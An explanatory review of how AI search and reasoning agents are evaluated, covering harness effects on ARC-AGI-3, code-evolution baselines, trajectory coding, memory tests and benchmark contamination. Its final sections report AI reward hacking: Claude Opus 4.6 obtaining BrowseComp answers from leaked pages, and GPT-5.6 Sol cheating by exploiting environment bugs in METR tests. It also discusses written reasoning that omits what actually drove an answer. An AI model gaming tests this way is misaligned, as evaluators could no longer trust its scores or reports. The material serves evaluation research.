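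OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two scores on this benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages the model's memory. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. The results below are for the semi-private games.

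| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The Standard harness suits comparisons between models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. A model that loses its earlier reasoning probably has to rediscover things, which takes more actions and costs more money. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made this argument in July for the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

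Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second score came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence against brute force in the games themselves, since blind exploration would have used more actions. ARC Prize based the human baseline on about 500 members of the public and didn't select them for puzzle skill, so the result doesn't show that Astra beats expert players.

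The score also doesn't count anything the model does between actions, so an agent could consider thousands of moves and be scored only on the one it makes. The official runs didn't measure how many possibilities the model considered internally. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and search programs.

Astra used fewer actions than people but cost much more. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game completed. If Astra's bill of $18,817 covers one pass through the 55 semi-private games, it cost about $342 per game, roughly 20 times what a person received for completing one.

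### Evolving programs or just sampling them

Some mathematical problems let researchers compare guided search with plain sampling without the difficulty of selecting the best candidate. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs that produce better mathematical constructions. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes changes to a collection of candidate programs. A scoring function tests each new program, and the best ones become the starting point for later rounds.

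One task is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A computer can instantly check for overlaps and calculate the sum, so the best of a thousand attempts is easy to identify. It is an open question whether the evolutionary loop finds better solutions than asking the same model many times.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine problems with a budget of $20 each. Because AlphaEvolve isn't public, they used ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type. In their simplest baseline, they sampled programs independently from a model and kept the best. In a slightly more elaborate one, they showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the better ones.

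Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential version did so on six. The sequential version also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so some of these results might change with more runs. Still, the results give little reason to credit the evolutionary loop with most of the success.

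The way people set up the problem made more difference. AlphaEvolve had improved the best bound for one inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better), and all the tested methods found the same value. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Hints also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in three of three runs when its instructions included expert advice, but in only one of three with minimal advice. So part of what looks like the program's strategy came from the people who wrote its instructions.

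Other results favour guided search. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. Both simple baselines reached 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Better guidance, a bigger budget or more expert help could each explain that gap. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) reports better solutions from combining a language model with basin-hopping, a classical method that repeatedly nudges a solution and then improves it locally. This suggests that search strategy can matter, even if ShinkaEvolve's strategy added little.

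### Does it matter if the answer is right?

A packing of circles is just as good if a program found it by luck on the thousandth try. A user who wants the name of a lost botanist will be equally satisfied however many pages the agent opened. People also can't try a million options without getting bored, so it seems odd to count that ability against a machine.

Brute force is sometimes the better method. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested language models on puzzles that involve rearranging a set of items through a sequence of moves. Breadth-first search, which tries all one-move sequences, then all two-move sequences and so on, solved them in under a tenth of a second. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed thirty. Across twelve models, accuracy ranged from 17% to 42% with reasoning alone, and from 76% to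 94% when the models could use tools. It is therefore sensible for an agent to hand such a puzzle to an exhaustive search program.

This argument is convincing to someone who already has a correct answer and has paid for it. It is less useful for predicting what the agent will do next, because effort per success affects both cost and the size of problem the agent can handle. An agent that is right 5% of the time needs 20 attempts per success on average, and it may make many attempts at an open research problem without any success. Cost alone isn't a decisive objection, though, since computation tends to get cheaper.

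Success on larger problems is harder to attribute to brute force because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. In the number game Countdown, the player combines a list of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Counting both orders for subtraction and division, there are 108 ways to combine three numbers and about 2.6 billion ways to combine seven. A computer that tried a billion a second would finish seven numbers in under three seconds, but ten would take 300 days. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) used Countdown and Sudoku to compare standard search algorithms with a language model that decides when to abandon a line of search. It reports that the model's advantage was greater on harder versions, as one would expect if the model's choices were really guiding the search.

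Repeated attempts by an agent have the same weakness. Suppose a question has two parts, and the agent has a 5% chance of getting each right. If it can check only the complete answer, it needs 400 attempts on average. If it can confirm the first part before starting the second, it needs about 20 attempts at each, or 40 in total. With three parts, the averages rise to 8,000 and 60. Two agents with similar scores on small problems can therefore differ greatly on larger ones.

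Evaluators can test for brute force without looking inside the agent. They can write questions of the same kind in several sizes, for example with two, four and six unknowns, and measure tool calls and tokens per success at each size. If effort grows roughly in line with the number of unknowns, the agent is probably using what it learns along the way. If each additional unknown multiplies the effort by a similar factor, the agent is relying largely on brute force, even if it scores well on the smaller questions.

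## What the record of an agent's steps shows

The number of tool calls per success measures how much an agent tried, but not how it chose what to try. To learn that, evaluators have to read the record of the agent's steps and check whether each result influenced the next action.

### A coding scheme for trajectories

Two readers can easily disagree about whether a search looks strategic, so they need a coding scheme, which is a set of rules for labelling what they read. This scheme uses yes-or-no questions to check for four signs of strategy.

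| Question | When to ask it | Answer yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the query follow from the last result? | at every search after the first | it uses a name, date or phrase that first appeared in that result, or changes the clue that the result failed to match |
| Does the agent drop dead ends? | when two searches in a row on one lead return nothing new and relevant | the next search follows a different lead |
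| Does it eliminate candidates? | when a result contradicts a clue about a named candidate | it stops pursuing that candidate and doesn't give it as the answer |
| Does it cross-check? | once, before the final answer | after finding its answer, it confirms at least one more clue on a separate page |

In the WebSailor example about the solar-powered fridge, the agent made two fruitless searches and then searched for the exact phrase "hole in the map", which counts as dropping a dead end. That search found a name, which the agent used in its next query, and later pages confirmed two other clues. No result contradicted a named candidate, so the example gives no evidence about ruling out candidates.

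Readers should review the record without knowing whether the final answer was correct, because a failed search tends to look aimless in hindsight. They should also start with the agent's written thoughts hidden, since the agent may write a reason that its actions don't support.

Rates measured from an agent's steps need a comparison. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (2026) reports that an agent searching for video clips rewrote its query 78.2% of the time when a search returned nothing relevant. Evaluators also need the rate after successful searches, because an agent that rewrites its query just as often after those isn't responding to the results.

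### Measuring agreement between readers

Suppose two readers judge whether each of 100 queries follows from the last result. Both say yes to 70 and no to 12. Reader A alone says yes to 10, and reader B alone says yes to 8. They agree on 82%, but two people who said yes most of the time would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

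Reader A says yes 80% of the time and reader B 78%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22 = 66.8%. With observed agreement of 82%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.668) / 0.332 = 0.46, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.6. These readers should discuss their disagreements, tighten the rule and code a new sample. Because steps in the same trajectory tend to resemble each other, they should also calculate the margin of error by resampling whole trajectories rather than single steps.

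### Six agents on the same questions

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of search trajectories, used a computer to code them. It tested six open models on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Every model had the same loop, document collection and search engine, with at most 128 turns and 150 minutes per question. People had already marked the documents that support each answer, so the researchers could check what every search retrieved.

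Each new query was classified by its word overlap with the previous one, which is the number of words the two share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A query with an overlap of at least 0.85 counts as a repeat, and one below 0.25 counts as a pivot to a new angle. Anything in between counts as adding or dropping a constraint.

This rule gives the same result every time, so readers can't disagree about it, but it can give the wrong result when wording and meaning differ. "Solar fridge developer" and "sun-powered refrigerator programmer" share no words, so the rule counts a paraphrase as a pivot. "Austin capitol building height" and "Olympia capitol building height" have a word overlap of 0.6, so the rule misses the move to a new candidate.

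| Agent | Accuracy | Turns with a search | Queries per turn | Pivots | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 31.8 | 1.00 | 46.6% | 5.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 27.7 | 1.00 | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 12.4 | 1.74 | 44.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 19.3 | 1.49 | 55.9% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 27.1 | 1.01 | 70.1% | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 10.6 | 1.87 | 47.5% | 0.0% |

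Agents that repeated themselves less were generally more accurate. Liu and colleagues measured this with Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Here Σd² is 64 and n is 6, so ρ = −0.83. The correlation with accuracy was −0.77 for search turns, +0.75 for queries per turn and +0.31 for pivots. Trying new angles was therefore not a sign of weakness.

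Tongyi DeepResearch's repeat rate was originally 4.8%. Its software sent some queries in a format that the test rejected, and excluding these calls lowered the rate to 1.5%. Without this correction, a formatting fault would have looked like poor strategy.

### How little six agents can establish

If repetition were unrelated to accuracy, all 720 orderings of the six agents would be equally likely. Of these, 42 (5.8%) give a correlation at least as strong as −0.83 in either direction. That is slightly above the usual 5% threshold, even before allowing for the several behaviours that Liu and colleagues examined. Without gpt-oss-120b, the correlation weakens to −0.70.

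The agents also differ in size, training and much else, any of which could affect both repetition and accuracy. And even gpt-oss-120b repeated only about 1.5 queries per question, so removing the repeats would do little to close its 36-point gap with GLM 5.1.

Liu and colleagues treat these correlations as descriptive and rely more on comparisons between agents on the same question. In these comparisons, a one-standard-deviation increase in repetition was associated with a 1.9-point lower chance of retrieving a document that contains the answer. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for stable differences between agents. Weak agents may therefore repeat themselves more without the repetition causing many of their failures.

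Whether an agent found a document containing the answer mattered far more. On 366 questions, some agents found one and others didn't. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The 2.2% figure suggests that the agents rarely answered from memory alone, although memory may still have helped them choose their queries.

### Why the number of searches misleads

A long trajectory can reflect a failure to find the answer rather than persistence, because an agent stops searching once it finds the answer. Incorrect attempts were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. When agents disagreed on a question, the correct ones made an average of 14 fewer search calls than the others. Stopping sooner would not necessarily have made the others correct, since failure also causes long searches.

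The count depends on the unit, as it does with SMTL's steps and tool calls. The agent gpt-oss-120b used three times as many turns as GLM 5.1 but only 1.6 times as many queries.

Later searches also tend to return fewer new results. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 trajectories from Tongyi DeepResearch and found that all ten results of the first search were new, but only 3.9 of ten were new from the eighth search onwards. Liu and colleagues report that between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added no new supporting document, when counted together with the page visits that followed.

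Those searches may have been useful. The labels mark only documents that support the correct answer, so a search counts as unproductive even if it rules out a wrong candidate. A person applying the coding scheme above could give the agent credit for that search.

### Sweeping and triangulating

Kimi K2.6 tends to search through many possibilities, while GLM 5.1 tends to use several clues to identify one candidate and then check it. GLM 5.1 correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and Kimi K2.6 correctly answered 68 that GLM 5.1 got wrong.

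To answer one question, an agent had to identify the author of a 2020 article through an interview. GLM 5.1 first identified the interviewer, then the author, and answered correctly after 19 turns. Kimi K2.6 guessed at later parts of the puzzle, including the game *Animal Crossing*, and pivoted 54 times. It used up 90 turns without finding the author.

Another question asked for the state bird of a state described by clues such as its population growth and the height of its capitol. Kimi K2.6 went through states and capitals, tested them against the clues and reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit and answered with the Himalayan monal. The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 37 and 38.

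Liu and colleagues describe Kimi K2.6's general approach as brute force, but sweeping can be sensible when there are only fifty states to check. A triangulating agent saves effort by committing early, which makes cross-checking more important. Matched-budget tests can show which approach uses less of the budget per success, and trajectories help explain why each one fails.

### Familiar methods, used for longer

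*REDSearcher* describes three patterns in the reasoning of its image-and-text agent. The agent breaks a question into smaller ones (decomposition), revisits earlier conclusions and changes its plan (reflection), and checks a candidate answer against further evidence (verification). All three were less common on easier tests. The paper doesn't explain how the patterns were labelled or whether independent readers agreed on the labels.

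Librarians, detectives and doctors routinely do all three, so none is superhuman in kind. The agent's prompt also included instructions to "plan extensively" before each tool call and reflect on the results, so part of what looks like a discovered strategy may be the agent following instructions.

Agents do exceed ordinary human practice in the number of look-ups they make. The text version of REDSearcher averaged about 90 tool calls per question after reinforcement learning, down from 101 before it. At three minutes per look-up, a person would need four and a half hours to do the same. That is a large advantage in speed and stamina. Scores also rose as the number of calls fell, which suggests some improvement in method. Neither the advantage nor the improvement requires a way of reasoning that people lack.

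The differences found so far in direct comparisons of people's and agents' search queries mostly reflect badly on agents. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) sorted both groups' query changes into the same categories, such as adding words, removing them or returning to an old query. Agents often went back to queries they had already tried, probably because they were stuck in loops. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), based on more than 14 million real search requests from agents, found that agents narrow a search more readily than they broaden it. Liu and colleagues add that people's idea of what they need tends to change as they learn, whereas agents often fix on their first framing and paraphrase it.

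### What a positive finding looks like in chess

Research on AlphaZero offers a much stronger test for a new way of reasoning. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that the program used but that seemed to be absent from human games. They then tested whether grandmasters could learn them. The method had four main steps:

1. They selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that the program learned late in training.
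2. They compared the network's internal activity along the line of play AlphaZero chose with its activity along lines it rejected. A candidate concept is a direction in that activity, represented by a list of numbers v, that separates the two.
3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games served as the comparison. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
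4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. In mathematical terms, step 2 finds the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every move compared, where z⁺ is the activity on the chosen line and z⁻ the activity on a rejected one. Step 4 uses the score

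novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero patterns,

and requires it to be positive however many patterns the reconstruction uses.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
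| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, these percentages imply a rise from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. That is encouraging, but the study had no control group of grandmasters who trained on other positions. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's move, which counted as the correct answer.

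AlphaZero's concepts were partly familiar to human players. In one puzzle, it moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreats, which makes a queen sacrifice work later. Schut and colleagues note that human players already provoke weaknesses this way. Combining that idea with a long-term sacrifice may be new.

Liu and colleagues, *REDSearcher* and the WebSailor team report nothing comparable. Liu and colleagues suggest training weaker agents on stronger agents' queries, which would resemble step 3, but they haven't tested it. Researchers without access to a model's internal activity could also run a version with people. They would show one group of skilled searchers an agent's successful trajectories, give another group ordinary search training for the same length of time, and test both on new questions. If the first group improved more, the agent's method would contain something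 that skilled searchers could learn but didn't already practise.

### When machine solutions look human

Another way to look for an unfamiliar method is to compare machine solutions with human ones. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The researchers collected over 20 million routes from 1,107 people, covering 150,000 maps with 10 to 24 cities. The human routes were about 10% longer than the shortest possible ones.

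An optimal route shared an average of 58.0% of its links with a human route, while two people's routes shared 50.3%. Optimal routes were also more human-like on three of the four other measures and about level on the fourth. Similarly, if several people guess a length of 100 metres and make different errors, the true value will usually be closer to each guess than another person's guess is.

Concorde, the program that found the optimal routes, solves a simplified mathematical version of the problem and repeatedly rules out invalid solutions. People draw routes in a completely different way, so a route that looks human can come from a very unhuman method. Unusual routes aren't necessarily better. Always going to the nearest unvisited city produced some of the least human-like routes in the study and often gives poor results. Researchers comparing search agents with people therefore need to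 look at the steps as well as the answers, and to measure how much people differ from each other.

### What written reasoning can leave out

The queries and results in a trajectory record what happened. The written thoughts are weaker evidence, because the reason given for an action may not match the computation that produced it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes cases where a misleading hint in the question changes a model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions the hint. WebSailor has a version of this problem because it learned from justifications that another model wrote after seeing the result of each action.

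Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably wasn't needed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises experiments that inserted mistakes into the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless text. In those experiments, the influence of the reasoning varied between models and tasks.

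Even when the reasoning as a whole matters, readers may misjudge which parts do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by restarting a model many times just before and just after it:

advantage = success rate after the step − success rate before it.

"Success" here usually means reaching the model's original final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first check changed nothing. During the second, the model found a wrong sign, which raised the success rate from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks looked equally important from the text alone. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

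Du and colleagues studied small models on mathematics, so their results may not carry over to search agents, whose thoughts have a visible consequence when they lead to a query. But the same method could test whether an apparent change of strategy improved an agent's chances of success. With 50 restarts at each point, a trajectory of 20 steps would need about 1,050 partial attempts, preferably on a fixed collection of documents so that the search results don't change between runs.

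## Ruling out memory, leaked answers and scoring exploits

A trajectory can look strategic even when the agent already knew the answer. An agent that had read the fridge-builder's blog during training could still make six searches and three page visits before naming his computer. An agent can also score well without good reasoning by coming across the benchmark's answers online or by exploiting a weakness in the scoring.

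### Answering with the tools removed

A closed-book test gives the model the same questions without any tools. In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* reported this test for six models on four benchmarks, with four attempts at each question. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%. The average across all 24 model-benchmark pairs was 38.9%.

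A correct closed-book answer can't have come from search, but it doesn't prove that the model had memorised the question. The model may have combined separate facts it knew, or guessed from a few plausible candidates.

These figures are pass@4, whereas the study's main results are avg@4, the average share of correct answers over four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 has an avg@4 of 60.4% on BrowseComp with search, but its closed-book pass@4 of 44.5% can't be used as the number of those points that come from memory. Its closed-book avg@4 could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it got each of its closed-book successes right in only one attempt out of four, to 44.5%, if it got them right every time.

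Search raises MiniMax M2.5's pass@4 by 28.5 points to 73.0%. The model therefore solved at least 28.5% of the questions only with search, just over half of the 55.5% it couldn't answer without tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro gains 49.4 points, so with search it solved at least 62% of the questions it couldn't answer without tools. These models can answer a large part of the benchmark from memory, but given four attempts with search, they also found most of the answers they didn't know.

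Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested 11 weaker systems without search on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, and none scored above 2%. The same systems scored between 19% and 69% on HotpotQA, an older set of two-step questions based on Wikipedia. Rousseau and colleagues concluded that BrowseComp-Plus questions can't be answered without documents. That was true of the systems they tested, the strongest of which was GPT-5-mini, but not of the larger models in *LiveBrowseComp*. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the closed-book test for every new model.

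### Searching after the evidence is gone

The second test in *LiveBrowseComp* left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the correct answer. It used the fixed collection from BrowseComp-Plus, so the researchers knew which documents to remove. Only unrelated documents and superficially relevant ones remained.

| Model | Pass@4 without tools | Pass@4 with search, evidence removed |
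|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with no search tool. The paper attributes this to "Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence", in which agents guess the answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it, so they fail when nothing confirms the guess.

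The result doesn't fit that account very well. An agent that relied on its memory and searched only to confirm its answer could have kept that answer when search turned up nothing better. Instead, the average score fell by three quarters, which suggests that agents readily abandon correct answers they remember. The paper acknowledges that retrieved documents can lead agents away from correct answers, but this looks more like deference to search results than dependence on memory.

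Other experiments have found strong deference. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested an agent on tasks where it had to piece the truth together from several records while another source directly stated a false answer. The agent could solve 81 of the tasks when the false claim was absent. With the claim present, it adopted the false answer in 84.0% of those tasks. When the researchers replaced one of the indirect routes with a direct statement of the truth, that share fell to 35.8%.

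In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two agents the correct answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions as tentative guesses, then let them search. Qwen3.5 answered correctly 46% of the time with the hint and 29% without it, and Nemotron 34% with it and 13% without. An agent that searched only to confirm its guess should have kept the correct answer more often, although some failures may be attempts that ended without a usable answer.

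To test whether models would give up their own wrong answers, researchers showed each model a wrong answer it had given earlier, stated confidently, together with passages that contained the right one. Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss repeated their mistake in at most 3% of cases, while Nemotron did so in 27.5%. Of the four, only Nemotron fits the description in *LiveBrowseComp* fairly well.

Differences in the instructions may also explain part of the fall. *LiveBrowseComp*'s closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check information and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed the search prompt might withhold an answer it remembered but couldn't confirm, and the scoring would count that as a failure. For many users, an honest report that the search found nothing would be better than a guess.

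Pagadala and colleagues found that passages without the answer can make some models decline to answer more often. Gemma declined in 57.8% of cases with such passages and 8.5% without any passages. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 41.8% and 2.0%. The comparison is rough, because every prompt without passages suggested an answer, while some prompts with passages didn't. Passages made little difference to gpt-oss, which often declined either way, or to Nemotron, which almost never did. To separate deference from caution, evaluators should use the same instruction about guessing in both conditions and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

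How firmly a model knows something probably matters as well. With no documents, GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 66% of the HotpotQA questions that Rousseau and colleagues tested. When every document it retrieved was false, it still answered 60%. Contrary evidence seems to sway models less on facts from well-known Wikipedia pages than on the obscure facts in BrowseComp.

The blocked-evidence result also fits Liu, Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents had a 2.2% success rate when they retrieved no document containing the answer. Memory may still influence which queries an agent tries.

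### Where the queries come from

To look for that influence, *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. A query counted as "model-originated" if that information appeared in the model's own reasoning before any search result. For every model tested, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. The paper presents this as evidence that agents are checking their own guesses instead of following leads.

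Expert searchers also guess and check. A librarian who suspects that a botanist worked at Kew Gardens will search Kew's archives before finding any page that mentions Kew. Kimi K2.6 also drew candidates from memory when it went through the states and found Idaho. A query that rephrases a clue from the question doesn't clearly fit either category. Without the same measurement for skilled people, we can't tell whether 60% is high.

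More worryingly, when a search in the study returned evidence for the answer, agents mentioned it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. One possible reason is that agents don't open the right pages. Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, and their two agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of attempts. Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage.

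A more direct test for memory is to find where the correct answer first appears in each successful trajectory. If the agent names it before it appears in any retrieved page, the agent already knew or guessed it. If it first appears in a search result, the agent probably found it by searching, although an unstated suspicion may have guided its queries.

### Questions too new to remember

The strongest way to exclude memory is to ask about things that happened after the model's training. *LiveBrowseComp* does this with 335 new questions based on obscure facts that were less than 90 days old at the time, taken from databases of news, films, games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Verifiers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question if they could replace every recent page.

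Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2%. The table below shows their scores with search (avg@4).

| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Difference from people on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | +12.2 points |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | +10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | +9.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | +7.3 |
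| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | +6.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | +2.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | +0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | −0.5 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | −2.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −3.0 |
| People | 30% | 31% | |

The paper emphasises how far the scores fell, but the best agents still did better than people. GPT 5.4's lead over the human rate shrank from 42 points to 12, and memory of the answers can't explain the remaining 12.

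That lead is less certain than it looks in the table because the size of the human trial is unknown. If people made 100 independent attempts, only the top three models would be above the 95% range for the human score, and if they made 30, none would. The study supports a modest advantage for the best agents it tested, far smaller than their BrowseComp scores would suggest. It didn't test the models that now score above 90% on BrowseComp, and those models could have a larger lead on new questions.

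It is also unclear how much of the fall is due to memory. MiniMax M2.5 scored twice as high as GLM 5.0 in the closed-book test, so if memory explained the fall, its score should have dropped much more than GLM 5.0's, but the two fell by similar amounts (32.4 and 30.5 points). The new questions also cover different subjects from BrowseComp, and all the agents used the same search service, which may index recent pages poorly. People found both sets about equally hard, but agents may struggle with some kinds of site that people handle easily.

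Researchers could tell these explanations apart by writing a third set of questions from the same six databases, using facts that are just as obscure but several years old. If agents did much better on the old facts than on the new ones and people didn't, memory would be the likely cause. If agents did equally badly on both, the problem would lie in the subjects or the sites.

The study's claim about rankings depends heavily on one model. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new questions, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. But DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores gives 0.77 with all eleven models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2, so the other ten models rank in nearly the same order on BrowseComp and the new questions.

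The researchers have published the new questions online, so later models may learn the facts, or the answers themselves, during training. A closed-book score below 2% in May 2026 therefore doesn't guarantee that a model released the following year will score as low.

### Finding the benchmark's answers

An agent with access to the live web may find pages that discuss the test it is taking. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of leakage:

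1. The search results include websites that host the benchmark. The researchers detect this by comparing web addresses with a list of known sites.
2. A page contains the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. They detect this by finding the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, then dividing its length by the length of the question.
3. A page contains both the question and the answer. A second language model judges whether this has happened.

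On one hand-labelled benchmark, the detector for the third level produced no false alarms but missed about one leak in six.

Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older multiple-choice set, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and was 97.5% accurate on most of those. Newer benchmarks had far fewer leaks.

The paper estimates from 149 biology and chemistry questions that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4 percentage points. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions where its search results included no suspicious sites. But the detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, and those three are worth two points at most. On two other benchmarks, the agent did worse on questions where it encountered suspicious sites, probably because harder questions led to longer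 searches. Because these comparisons are between different questions, they can't separate the effect of leakage from that of difficulty.

Closing the leak and repeating the same questions is more informative than marking the leaked answers wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model obtained some BrowseComp answers without solving the questions. An improved detection process flagged 11 such cases in the multi-agent test. Anthropic blocked more pages and ran the 11 questions again, and the model still got eight right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

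For single agents, Anthropic took the stricter approach and marked flagged answers wrong without repeating the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 lost three answers this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, lost nine, and its score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Corrections of this size hardly affect a comparison with people who score 30%, but they cover only the cases the process detected.

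Anthropic uses more layers of checking for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. It blocks known sources of leaks in searches and page visits, and uses another model to check every transcript for signs of contamination. Staff then review the flagged transcripts and mark the answers wrong in confirmed cases.

### How a scoring rule changes the result

Software tasks offer more ways to succeed without doing the work, because the agent acts inside the environment that tests it. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids.

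METR then estimated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

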